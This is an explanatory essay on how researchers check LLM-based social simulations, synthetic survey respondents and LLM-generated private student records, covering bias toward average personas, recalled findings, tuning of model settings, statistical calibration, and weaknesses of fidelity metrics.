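Agents' politeness matters most when the simulation is about conflict. Taillandier and colleagues warn that safety training can stop agents from being hostile, so a simulation of radicalisation might show no danger where there is some. They infer this from how the models are trained and do not measure it. Agents are not always nice, however. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compare several studies of cooperation games. In one, older models forgave far more betrayal than people do. In another, models never cooperated again after a single betrayal, and in a third, most models greedily used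 up a shared resource. The bias evidently depends on the model and the game, which makes it hard to correct for.

### Agents that are too alike

Wu and colleagues say that language models tend to act as an "average persona". Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, so it favours common responses over rare ones. In one experiment, GPT-4 played a game in which players pick a number and try to come closest to two-thirds of the average. The numbers it chose most often were the same as people's, but it chose other numbers much less often than people did.

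In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), the main effects in simulated experiments closely matched those in human experiments, with a correlation of 0.915. But the agents' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. A researcher who compared only the average effects would have missed this difference.

The average is enough to answer some questions but gives the wrong answer to others, as in a model of riots that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 will join a riot once a certain number of others, their threshold, have joined. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If everybody has a threshold of 50, nobody starts, even though the average threshold is almost the same.

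Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent studies and found that 14 compared their agents with some evidence about people. All 14 compared averages, but only nine compared variation, and seven of those nine found that the agents varied less than people do. The sample is small, and the reviewers picked it from leading conferences and highly cited papers, so ordinary practice may be worse.

### Personas that become caricatures

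More detailed personas can make agents less uniform but introduce a different error. In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) simulated a Twitter-like network of 500 agents, with personas taken from a large survey of American voters. An agent's instructions might say that it was a strong Democrat, had voted for Joe Biden, loved scientists and hated Donald Trump. Every statement came from a real survey answer, and the personas look convincing.

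The agents followed almost nobody from the other party, whereas earlier research found that 20% to 33% of follows on the real Twitter cross party lines. The gap is more striking because half of each agent's feed came from an algorithm that favoured posts by the other party.

Michailidis and Santos then deleted the party label and the lists of loves and hates from the personas. Ties between the parties increased significantly, even though the agents kept their liberal or conservative views. Deleting the same statements only from the agents' public profiles made little difference. The researchers conclude that the language model treats a description as an instruction. A person who dislikes Trump may still follow a Republican who posts about football, but an agent whose prompt includes "You hate Donald Trump" is less likely to.

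These results show that the wording of the personas can decide how polarised the simulated network becomes. They are preliminary and come from one small model, GPT-4o mini, though each setting ran ten times. They don't show which persona is right, because removing true facts about a voter until the network looks realistic would itself be tuning for plausibility. Larooij and Törnberg, who are critics of the field, created the simulation design and had used it to test ways of fixing social media, so their work has the same problem.

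### Findings recalled from the training text

A Smallville agent named Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the eighteenth-century economist. That mistake is easy to spot, but it is much harder to notice when a model reproduces the published result of a social experiment described in its training data.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and a simulation of the "naming game" has become the main test case. In this game, randomly paired agents each pick a word, earning points if the words match and losing points if they don't. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli found that whole populations of language-model agents settled on one word without anyone coordinating them.

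In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) showed 14 language models the game's instructions and asked whether they recognised the situation. Most identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge. Agents that repeat textbook advice would reach the same agreement as agents that develop a convention for themselves, so researchers can't tell from the agreement alone which happened.

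Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models had misunderstood the game. When questioned, every model they tested described it as a game against one opponent, not a population. If each pair had stuck to its first successful word, different pairs would have kept different words and the population would never have agreed. Small groups of agents that refused to switch words could also overturn an established word, which a memorised ending would not allow. This reply is strong for the naming game, where the literature doesn't specify which word should win, but weaker for games with a famous result. Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge that in their informal tests of one such game, the ultimatum game, most models' answers attributed their choices to the existing literature.

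*The PIMMUR Principles* reports that six recent models identified the purpose of the audited simulations from their instructions in 65.2% of cases. The figure was 50.8% in a smaller pilot with older models, so the problem may be growing as models improve, though the two samples differed.

A model that recognises an experiment doesn't necessarily act on that knowledge, but in one reproduction there were signs that it did. The original study had tested the theory that friendships become balanced, so that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Agents who could see everyone's relationships reached balance 60.7% of the time, and they often mentioned the theory by name in their reasoning. When they had to work out the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4%. Some of the fall may be because they knew less about who liked whom. In another reproduction, which looked at how social networks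 grow, the original pattern still appeared after the redesign. The reproductions mainly compare one simulation with another, so they are better evidence that results depend on the design than of which design is closer to human behaviour.

### Checking the writing when the question is about the network

Sometimes researchers use real data but compare the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg found several studies that were meant to show how people influence one another but checked the style of the agents' writing. Natural-sounding posts are weak evidence of what a feed algorithm does to a social network, because that depends on what users share, how they react to what they see and whom they follow.

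One of the reviewed studies simulated how early likes and dislikes on Reddit sway later readers, and compared the agents' reactions with those of people. The comparison showed that the agents followed the crowd more than people did, which reading the agents' comments alone would not have revealed.

### The case for exploratory use

Defenders reply that a simulation can be useful without being accurate. Schelling's model taught social scientists something about segregation, although it copies no real city. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) recommends using agents to pilot experiments that nobody has tried. Park and colleagues wanted designers to use them for early prototypes, never as a substitute for real people. Larooij and Törnberg similarly suggest that the agents may be most useful for generating ideas at an early stage. Taillandier and colleagues add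 training games to these uses, because the aim there is a lively character.

Many defenders also think the problems can be solved. Jacy Anthis and colleagues call such simulations a promising research method if researchers can manage the simulations' bias and lack of diversity. Most researchers also make fairly modest claims about their results. Wu and colleagues found that 18 of the 21 studies they examined claimed to show only broad patterns in group behaviour.

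This defence works as long as somebody tests the idea on people afterwards, because a bad idea then leads only to one failed experiment. The defence works less well when the simulation discourages a study that should have gone ahead, for example because agents that avoid conflict made a risky design look safe. The comparison with Schelling is also too generous. His model is useful because anyone can follow how a household's rule leads to segregation, which isn't possible with a language model that has billions of parameters.

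Judging a simulated society by whether its agents seem human fails altogether when a company or government acts on the result. Like a climate model whose errors cancel out, a simulated society can match a pattern such as polarisation for the wrong reasons. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, warn against using such a simulation to test interventions, because it may wrongly predict the effect of changing one of the real causes.

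### Proposals for better tests

Zhao and colleagues propose a four-level scale and a checklist. Modellers would first define the pattern they want to explain, then say which parts of the simulation correspond to which real causes, and what evidence supports the match. Wu and colleagues want researchers to report variation as well as averages, and to check variation most carefully when the question depends on differences between people. Michailidis and Santos propose removing parts of a persona, as standard practice, to see what changes.

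*The PIMMUR Principles* sets out six requirements for simulated societies. Agents should have varied profiles, actually interact and keep lasting memories. They should not receive instructions that dictate the result or be able to guess the experiment's purpose. Researchers should also compare the agents' behavior with real data. Only 14 of the 576 simulations met all six requirements. It may be impossible to hide the purpose of famous experiments from the agents, since newer models were trained on text about nearly all of them.

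Other researchers would change the models themselves. Taillandier and colleagues favour combining traditional rules with language models, which would make more of the simulation open to inspection. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* proposes looking inside the language model to find what drives an agent's behaviour and then adjusting it. That could restore the kind of parameter modellers lost, although they would still need data to set it.

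### What a test of a new feed would look like

Suppose a social network wants to know whether showing people more posts from the other political party would lead them to follow more of that party's members. The best material for a test would be an earlier experiment in which the network showed these extra posts to a random half of its users.

Researchers would set up the agents using only data from the old feed. They would match the agents to real users on how often they repost, how often they follow someone after seeing a post from either party, and how much they vary in both. They would then stop editing the prompts, switch the agents to the new feed, and compare the change in follows with the change in the real experiment, whose results they had held out.

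Suppose the share of follows that crossed party lines rose from 22% to 24% in the real experiment. A simulation in which it rose from 22% to 35% would match the starting point but overestimate the effect of the new feed. If the simulated share instead rose from 10% to 12%, the starting point would be wrong but the change would be right, and that simulation might be the better guide to this decision.

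Researchers would need to run each feed many times, because a difference of two points could easily be due to chance. The experiment's results should be newer than the language model's training data, so that the model can't recall them. Researchers should also try a simple model with a few fixed rules. If it predicts the change equally well, the personas and conversations have added computation without improving accuracy.

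A simulation that passed could reasonably help choose between similar feeds. Trusting it on a different kind of change, such as hiding follower counts, would require a separate held-out experiment. Social networks can run such experiments on their own users, but outside researchers usually need a network's cooperation to get the data.

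## Synthetic survey respondents and the choice of settings

Opinion surveys should be easier to simulate than whole societies because the simulated people don't have to interact, and researchers often have real answers to compare with the simulated ones. But researchers can also use those answers to try one setting after another and keep whichever gives the closest match.

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a particular person would. Researchers call a set of these respondents a silicon sample and use it to pilot questionnaires, predict the results of experiments and study people who are hard to recruit. Cummins (2026) notes in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* that companies such as Ipsos, Qualtrics and Toluna already market synthetic respondents.

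### Turning a model into a respondent

The researcher starts with a short profile, often taken from a real survey. An example in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a white American man in his thirties who went to college, is a strong Democrat and rarely follows politics. The researcher then tells the model to answer "as this person would" and gives it the question with numbered options. The researcher repeats this for hundreds or thousands of profiles and analyses the answers as if people had given them.

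The researcher has to pick a model and, for most models, a temperature, which controls how much chance affects the output. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so respondents with the same profile give almost the same answers. Many newer models instead have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much text they generate before answering.

The profile given to a model can contain only age and gender, or also income, religion and politics. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' answers with those of Americans who had taken the World Values Survey. Giving the models profiles with several attributes produced no clear overall improvement and often made the match worse.

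Researchers also have to decide whether to ask the questions all at once or one at a time. The prompt in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) contains the whole questionnaire. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, asked one question at a time and included a few of the respondent's earlier answers. They note that most earlier studies asked each question in isolation. Only a simulated woman's profile then connects her answer about taxes with her answer about immigration, so the two answers are unrelated among women with the same profile. If the model gets all the questions at once, it can make the answers consistent with each other, perhaps more consistent than real people's answers are.

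### Two scales and 252 settings

Cummins ran two studies to find out how much such choices matter. In each, he varied four of them and tried every combination.

| Choice | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine models | Four models |
| Randomness or effort | Four temperatures, or high and low reasoning effort | Three temperatures, or high and low reasoning effort |
| Facts about the person | None, age and gender, or extensive | All the other survey answers, or a reduced profile |
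| Form of the prompt | All questions together, one scale at a time, or one question at a time | Interview, narrative or bullet points |
| Total combinations | 252 | 66 |

Study 1 used 85 real people who had completed two psychological scales. On the first, they rated how far they agreed with six statements about whether people generally get what they deserve (belief in a just world). On the second, they rated their gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans, and the score was the difference between the two ratings. Cummins simulated all 85 people with each of the 252 settings and compared the results with the real answers on three criteria.

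He first checked whether people who scored high in reality also scored high in the simulation. The correlation between real and simulated scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.40 on the just-world scale and from −0.29 to 0.22 on the gut-feelings scale. Even the best settings therefore gave poor predictions of who would score high.

He then measured how far the distribution of one set of scores would have to shift to match another. On the just-world scale, two random halves of the human sample were typically 0.05 apart, while the silicon samples were on average 0.19 from the human sample. On the gut-feelings scale, the figures were 0.03 and 0.07.

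The last criterion was the correlation between the two scales, which is probably what a social psychologist would want to know. Among the real people it was 0.26, while in the silicon samples it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. GPT-3.5 came closest, with 0.24, when Cummins set the temperature to 1, gave it extensive profiles and asked one question at a time. With the other settings unchanged, the correlation was 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. It neither rose nor fell steadily with temperature, so nobody could have guessed from this pattern which temperature to use.

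Settings that did well on one criterion often did badly on another. A setting's match to the spread of scores on one scale was almost unrelated to its match on the other. Settings that ranked people better on the just-world scale did tend to match its spread better, but they were slightly worse at reproducing the link between the scales.

A sample of 85 is small, so Cummins checked how much this mattered. When he split the real people in half at random, the correlation typically differed between the halves by 0.24. The typical silicon sample was off by 0.26, only slightly more, so some of the apparent error comes from the human data. But that can't explain why the settings disagreed so much, since they all simulated the same 85 people. Chance within each setting isn't a good explanation either, because the usable settings with a temperature of zero covered the same range, from −0.40 to 0.78.

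The setting that most often beat the human benchmark used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, with high reasoning effort and no demographic information. In 89% of the splits where Cummins could make the comparison, it came closer to one half of the people than the other half did. Its prompts contained no information about the people it was supposed to simulate, so it could not have produced the right correlation by simulating those individuals.

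### Repeating a published success

Study 2 reran part of *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), one of the most cited papers on silicon samples. Argyle and colleagues took people's answers to a survey about the 2016 US election, hid one answer at a time, such as how the person voted, and had GPT-3 fill it in from the person's other answers. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers went together, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the people and in the silicon sample. The two sets of values were similar. When Cummins recomputed the comparison, they had a correlation of 0.72, and the individual values differed by 0.05 on average.

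To save money, Cummins used 500 of the roughly 2,400 respondents. Of the 66 settings, 53 gave enough usable output, and their correlations with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The other 13 failed because the models refused to guess people's age, gender or race. When Cummins left out those three items, all 66 settings were usable and the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.86. A researcher who tried only one setting could therefore have reported a strong correlation or almost none.

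The top correlation of 0.84 is also less impressive than it looks. It came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, which is high enough that models sometimes produce nonsense. Among settings that returned complete answers for at least 100 people, the highest correlation was 0.78, so the 0.84 must be based on fewer than 100 of the 500. This setting had a higher correlation than the original GPT-3 sample, but its values differed from the human ones by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.05 for the GPT-3 sample. In Study 1, GPT-3.5 with the same temperature and full profiles ranked in the bottom third for the link between the two scales.

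Cummins presents the results of both studies as specification curves. To make one, a researcher lists the defensible ways of doing an analysis, runs them all and plots the results in order, so that readers can see whether a finding depends on a particular choice. Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026), in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, applied the same idea to prompts, using six models and three questions from a survey about the 2024 US election. The direction of the difference between the parties was fairly stable, coming out the same in 95% of cases on two questions and 83% on the third. Its size was much less trustworthy, because on the well-posed questions the simulated gap was 1.7 to 2.2 times the real one.

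Crainic and colleagues also estimated how much each choice mattered. On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16% of the variation in the answers and the model for 6.5%, while on the other two questions the choice of model mattered most, so researchers can't solve the problem by standardising one setting. The exaggerated gaps also show a limit of specification curves, which reveal errors that depend on the settings but will look reassuringly stable if nearly every setting exaggerates.

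### Why the best-looking setting disappoints

In Study 1, Cummins obtained 232 usable estimates of the link between the two scales, ranging from −0.40 to 0.78. If they had been spread evenly, about eight would have fallen within 0.02 of the human value by chance, almost wherever in the range that value was. Anyone who tries that many settings and keeps the closest will get a near-perfect match, even if no setting can predict people's answers.

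The same thing happens in a milder form when the settings do have some skill, because a setting's score on a particular group of people is partly skill and partly luck. Suppose 50 settings would all correlate with human answers at 0.60 in the long run, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 0.08. The highest of the 50 scores will then be about 0.78 on average. A researcher who reports that score overstates the setting's long-run correlation by about 0.18, and the same setting should score about 0.60 on new people. If the settings differ in skill, choosing the highest-scoring one helps, but its score is still likely to be too high.

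Cummins tested this by splitting the real people into two halves, choosing the best setting on one half and trying it on the other. In Study 1, that setting gave a correlation of 0.169 on the first half, where the true correlation was 0.165, an error of 0.003 before rounding. On the second half it gave −0.02 where the true correlation was 0.357, so the error rose to 0.381. In Study 2, the chosen setting's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

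The most likely reason for the difference is sample size, since each half had 250 people in Study 2 and about 42 in Study 1. In Study 1, the human correlation changed by 0.19 between halves, so even a perfect match to the first half would have missed the second by that much. Study 2's result is encouraging because it suggests that some settings really are better than others for a given task and that a researcher with enough human data can find them. However, each study used only one split, and another split could have given different numbers.

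### What silicon samples get right

The best evidence for the method comes from experiments. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants in each condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Memory of published results can't fully explain this accuracy, because the correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended.

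The predicted effects were too large on average, which a correlation does not measure. It would be 1 even if every predicted effect were exactly twice the real one. As with the simulated feed, a model can also predict a change correctly while getting the starting point wrong. This may not matter to a company choosing between two advertisements, but it would matter to a pollster.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes another large test, with more mixed results. Researchers simulated 156 published experiments in psychology and management, and the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the false positive problem appeared again. Depending on the model, the simulations produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. A simulation that produces an effect nearly everywhere will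 agree with most published findings, because journals mostly publish studies that found effects.

Some newer approaches look stronger. One team interviewed about 1,000 Americans at length and built a simulated version of each. Hullman and colleagues report that these simulations predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them two weeks later. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In a proper test on studies held out of training, their best model matched the distribution of human answers 36% better than the same model did before this training.

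Jacy Anthis's team reviewed 53 comparisons between models and human subjects. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025), Anthis said that one more year of work could bring substantial improvements. The tests from autumn 2026 are not very encouraging.

Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they also report that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

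Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports nearly the opposite fault in a system called THESEUS, which pulled every group towards an even split. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in such results. But the two findings can both be true if the direction of the error depends on the system and its settings.

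Verasight also tested synthetic polls on 14 Senate races in November 2026, before anyone could have tuned the polls to match the results. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the synthetic polls typically missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day.

Matching the totals for each question may not be enough. Kumagae and Kaneko looked for the simulated respondent closest to each real one across 100 questions. They compared six models with a crude generator that drew each answer at random from the real totals for that question, ignoring any link between a person's answers. In the main settings, all six models produced less close matches than the generator. However, the generator had the advantage of using the real totals, and some larger models, or models with more reasoning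 effort, came close to it or beat it.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) suggests why whole respondents are hard to match. It compared 14,000 synthetic respondents with the Europeans they were modelled on. The real people's answers to 15 questions varied in nearly ten independent ways, but the synthetic answers varied in only about five. The model seems to infer most of a person's opinions from a few facts in the profile, but real opinions are less predictable.

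### Choosing settings without looking at the results

The simplest protection is not to tune towards the expected answer. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) changed their prompts only to make the models give usable answers. If a simulated player in a bargaining game had to accept or reject an offer, they could reword the prompt until the model reliably did one or the other, but they did not reword it to bring the acceptance rate closer to that of humans.

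This rule helped preserve an embarrassing result. When Aher and colleagues simulated people guessing the answers to obscure factual questions, some of the more advanced models had almost every simulated person give the exact right answer. A researcher tuning for realism would have been tempted to tell the model to make mistakes, and the guesses would have looked human only because of that instruction. The rule stops researchers from hiding errors, but it doesn't prevent errors, since a prompt that always gets usable answers can still get wrong ones.

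Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance what the silicon sample is for, which human data to use as the benchmark and which criterion to judge the sample by, and ideally register these decisions publicly. They should then report how the results vary across reasonable settings, choose a setting using one part of the human data and test it on the rest.

A held-out test measures accuracy only for the kinds of question it covers. Hullman and colleagues describe a way to make that coverage explicit. Researchers list every variant of an economic game they care about, such as versions with different numbers of players or sums of money, and draw a random sample. They collect human answers for the sampled variants, then use some to choose the prompt and the rest to measure its accuracy. The measured accuracy applies to the whole list, but not to games outside it.

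### Correcting the model with real answers

Even an accurate model can mislead if its errors follow a pattern. If it overestimates charitable donations by $5 for Democrats and underestimates them by $5 for Republicans, the overall average can be right while the estimated gap between the parties is off by $10. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model classified 90% of cases correctly, yet an analysis based on its output was biased by roughly 30%. The analysis's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

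They therefore favour statistical calibration, in which researchers measure the model's error on a sample of real people and subtract it. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of adults support a policy. The model simulates 10,000 people, and 60% of them say yes. The researcher also asks 200 real people, and 52% say yes. The model then answers for those same 200 people from their profiles, and gets 61%. On people whose answers are known, the model was 9 points too high, so the researcher takes 9 points off the large simulation:

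0.60 − (0.61 − 0.52) = 0.51

For this to work, the model's average error on the 200 must be a good guide to its average error on the 10,000, which requires several assumptions. The model does not have to be accurate. If it had predicted 80% for the 10,000 and 81% for the 200, the corrected estimate would still be 0.51.

The 200 people must be a random sample of the population that the 10,000 profiles represent, or the researcher must be able to reweight them to resemble one. If they are all students, the 9 points measure only the model's error for students. The researcher must use the same model, prompt and settings for both groups. The model must not have been trained on the 200 people's answers, so the researcher shouldn't use those answers to choose the settings either. A setting picked because it fits those answers will have an unusually small error on them, so the correction will be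 too small. The human sample must also be large enough to measure the error reliably. Hullman and colleagues stress that no method can guarantee the right answer from a single sample.

The corrected figure of 0.51 is not necessarily better than the 0.52 from the real people alone. The same sum, written differently, starts from the human average:

corrected estimate = 0.52 − λ × (0.61 − 0.60)

With λ = 1 this gives 0.51 again. The term in brackets is how much more in favour the 200 people seem than the wider population, judging by their profiles. The correction helps offset an unlucky sample if the model predicts individual answers well, but mostly adds noise if it predicts them badly. Researchers using prediction-powered inference choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor model gets a λ near zero and does little harm.

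For example, if the model's answers vary about as much as people's do and correlate with them at 0.35, setting λ = 1 makes the corrected estimate only as precise as a survey of about 150 people, which is worse than ignoring the model. The best λ in this case is about 0.34, which gives an estimate of 0.517 with the precision of a survey of about 227 people and reduces the margin of error from 6.9 percentage points to 6.5.

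Gains in practice have been about this size. Hullman and colleagues report that in one study, adding 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions. In another, based on two large social surveys, the improvement was up to 14%. Simulating more people does not help much, because the limit is how well the model predicts each person. When Verasight increased the number of simulated people in THESEUS from 500 to 5,000, the error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7.

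Better models and better statistics may raise these gains. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several kinds of correction improve precision, and provides software for dividing a budget between human and simulated answers. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using past surveys to predict which questions the model will handle badly, so that researchers can assign more of their human sample to those questions.

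Cummins, like Hullman and colleagues, questions whether a researcher who has collected enough real answers to check or correct a silicon sample still needs it. For a cheap online survey, the researcher probably doesn't. Calibration makes more sense when each human answer is expensive and small gains in precision matter, as in a trial of a health programme.

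## Synthetic student records that match summary statistics

Researchers can often compare silicon samples with real answers, but they usually can't compare synthetic records with the confidential originals, because the synthetic data is meant to keep the real data private. They have to trust the organisation that holds the real records, which usually tests the synthetic ones with a fidelity metric, a score of how closely they match chosen statistics of the real data.

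*ReLEAF* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026) describes a platform of the same name, developed at Kyoto University, that shares data on how Japanese schoolchildren study. Researchers download synthetic records and explore them on their own computers. If they find something they want to publish, they send the platform a research question and their analysis code. A human reviewer checks that the output won't expose any individual student, and the researchers then receive the results for the real records, but never the records themselves. The usual alternative is a secure research environment, where access can take far longer. Ito and colleagues cite waits of 8 to 15 months at three British health data providers.

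### How a language model fills in the records

Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation*, tested the method on three years of data from a digital textbook called BookRoll, with 120 seventh-graders in each year. Each student's record contains the minutes spent on maths in the morning, afternoon, evening and overnight in each of 17 weeks (68 numbers), and whether the exam result was low, average or high.

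To make a synthetic version, the data holder calculates a few summary statistics and adds random noise to them. The amount of noise follows a standard called differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a single student. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one student, and any set S of possible outputs, the procedure A must satisfy

P(A(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) in S) + δ

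Ito and colleagues chose ε = 1 and δ = 0.001. Swapping one student for another can therefore make a given output at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ.

In the first year, the only private statistics were the shares of zeros, meaning how often students recorded no study in each part of the day. Ito and colleagues gave these figures to three language models and asked each to write a program that generates "a realistic dataset" of high-, average- or low-achieving students. They pooled the output and drew 120 synthetic students at random. The real data determined how often students recorded no study, but most of the rest came from assumptions about 12- and 13-year-olds in the models' programs. In later years, the models also received suggestions based on how earlier findings had differed from the real results.

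A computer scored the finished records, and nobody judged them by eye. For each student and part of the day, it calculated the median, mean, standard deviation, variance, maximum and root mean square over the 17 weeks, which gave 24 numbers per student. It then compared the distribution of each number between real and synthetic students with the same level of exam result, and averaged the differences. On this metric, the method did about as well as a neural network trained on the real records.

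The metric cannot detect errors in the order of the weeks. If someone shuffled every student's weeks, all 24 numbers would stay the same, and so would the score.

### The pilot's confirmation rates

Ito and colleagues then asked four researchers to explore the synthetic data and submit their findings for validation. A typical question was how the time of day students study relates to their exam results. The researchers rated each of their 25 requests 0 if none of its findings held in the real data, 0.5 if some did and 1 if most did.

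| Year of data | None confirmed | Some confirmed | Most confirmed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2023 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 2024 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| All | 8 | 16 | 1 | 0.36 |

Ito and colleagues summarise this as an average of 36% of findings confirmed. That figure is less precise than it sounds, because it averages the researchers' own ratings instead of counting individual findings. But only one request in 25 mostly held up, which is a poor result under any scoring method.

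The three synthetic datasets had similar fidelity scores, but their average ratings ranged from 0.27 to 0.50. Ito and colleagues conclude that fidelity metrics may not capture how useful the data are in practice. With only five to eleven requests a year, the differences between years could be due to chance. Some findings would also have failed with a perfect generator, because a random sample of 120 synthetic students will contain chance patterns.

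Ito, Hsu and Ogata, in *Trustworthy Secondary Use of Educational Big Data with ReLEAF*, describe a focus group with four graduate students who had used the platform in this way. The students noticed that the synthetic data tended to confirm their hypotheses, but the real data then didn't. This is probably because a language model asked for realistic low-achieving students reproduces common beliefs about them, and researchers' hypotheses often come from the same beliefs.

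### Two tables with the same columns

Synthetic data can match every column statistic and still be badly wrong. For example, suppose a school records how many minutes four students study in the morning and evening, and someone makes a synthetic version of the records.

| Student | Real morning | Real evening | Synthetic morning | Synthetic evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
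| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

All four columns have an average of 25 minutes and the same spread, so a metric that compares columns one at a time gives the synthetic table a perfect score. But in the real table, students who study more in the morning also study more in the evening, with a correlation of 1, while in the synthetic table they study less in the evening, with a correlation of −1. A teacher looking for students who need help would notice the real student who studies for only 20 minutes in total, but would find no such student in the synthetic table, where everyone studies for 50 minutes.

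Many evaluations do compare pairs of columns, which would catch this, but that may not be enough in a larger table. *OmniSynth* (Zhu, Doremus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common metrics would detect deliberate damage to copies of two health datasets. When a false correlation was introduced between two variables, the metric meant to detect changed correlations barely changed, probably in part because it averages over all pairs. Ten columns make 45 pairs, so an error of 0.9 in a single pair changes the average by only 0.02.

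Other metrics also have weaknesses. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six pairs of popular metrics through simple tests with known answers. In one test, the real and synthetic data did not overlap in one dimension but were identical in many others. Every metric failed a large number of the tests, and many did not measure the basic property they were designed to measure.

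Timing errors are especially easy to miss. *Seq2Synth* (Kwon, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators on records that build up over time, such as bank transactions and shop sales. Generators with nearly perfect scores on overall distributions still produced duplicate dates and gaps in records that should have been complete. On one set of financial records, a generator scored 0.992 out of 1 for its overall distributions but 0.759 for its dates. Ranking the generators by the accuracy of their dates instead of their overall distributions reversed the order of 36% of pairs.

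### Counting groups of similar students

Inoue and Yasutake (2026), in *What Fidelity Metrics Miss*, looked for an error of this kind in ReLEAF. They used a later version of the data, with four cohorts of 117 to 120 students, 18 weeks and six parts of the day. Their check works as follows:

1. For one week, describe each student by six numbers, the study time in each part of the day, all put on a common scale.
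2. Link two students if the distance between their six numbers is below a threshold.
3. Count the groups. Students belong to the same group if a chain of links connects them, and a student with no links is a group of one.
4. Repeat this for every week and see how much the count changes over the term.

They measured the change with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the weekly counts divided by their average.

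| Cohort | Groups per 100 students, synthetic | Groups per 100 students, real | Variation, synthetic | Variation, real | Real ÷ synthetic variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24.5 | 25.8 | 0.149 | 0.539 | 3.6 |
| 2023 | 16.3 | 25.2 | 0.152 | 0.399 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 23.5 | 29.1 | 0.086 | 0.423 | 4.9 |
| 2025 | 37.7 | 39.9 | 0.126 | 0.431 | 3.4 |

The synthetic data nearly matched the real average number of groups per week in 2022 and 2025 but was less accurate in the other two years. In all four years, the weekly count varied far too little. In 2022, the synthetic cohort averaged about 29 groups a week, and the count typically differed from that average by about 4. The real cohort averaged about 31, with a typical difference of about 17.

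Most of this gap probably arose because total study time varied much more from week to week in the real cohorts than in the synthetic ones. Inoue and Yasutake found that such variation is enough to produce a gap of this size. A graph of average study time per week would therefore have revealed much of the problem, with no need to count groups.

### Busy examination weeks that never happened

Study time in the synthetic records also peaked in the wrong weeks. The week of the mid-term examination ranked first or second for study time in every synthetic cohort, but between ninth and fifteenth out of 18 in the real cohorts.

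Anyone checking the synthetic data by eye would probably have found the peak before exams reassuring, because students are expected to study then. Inoue and Yasutake don't try to explain why the real data lacks this peak. Perhaps the students revised on paper, which the digital textbook cannot record.

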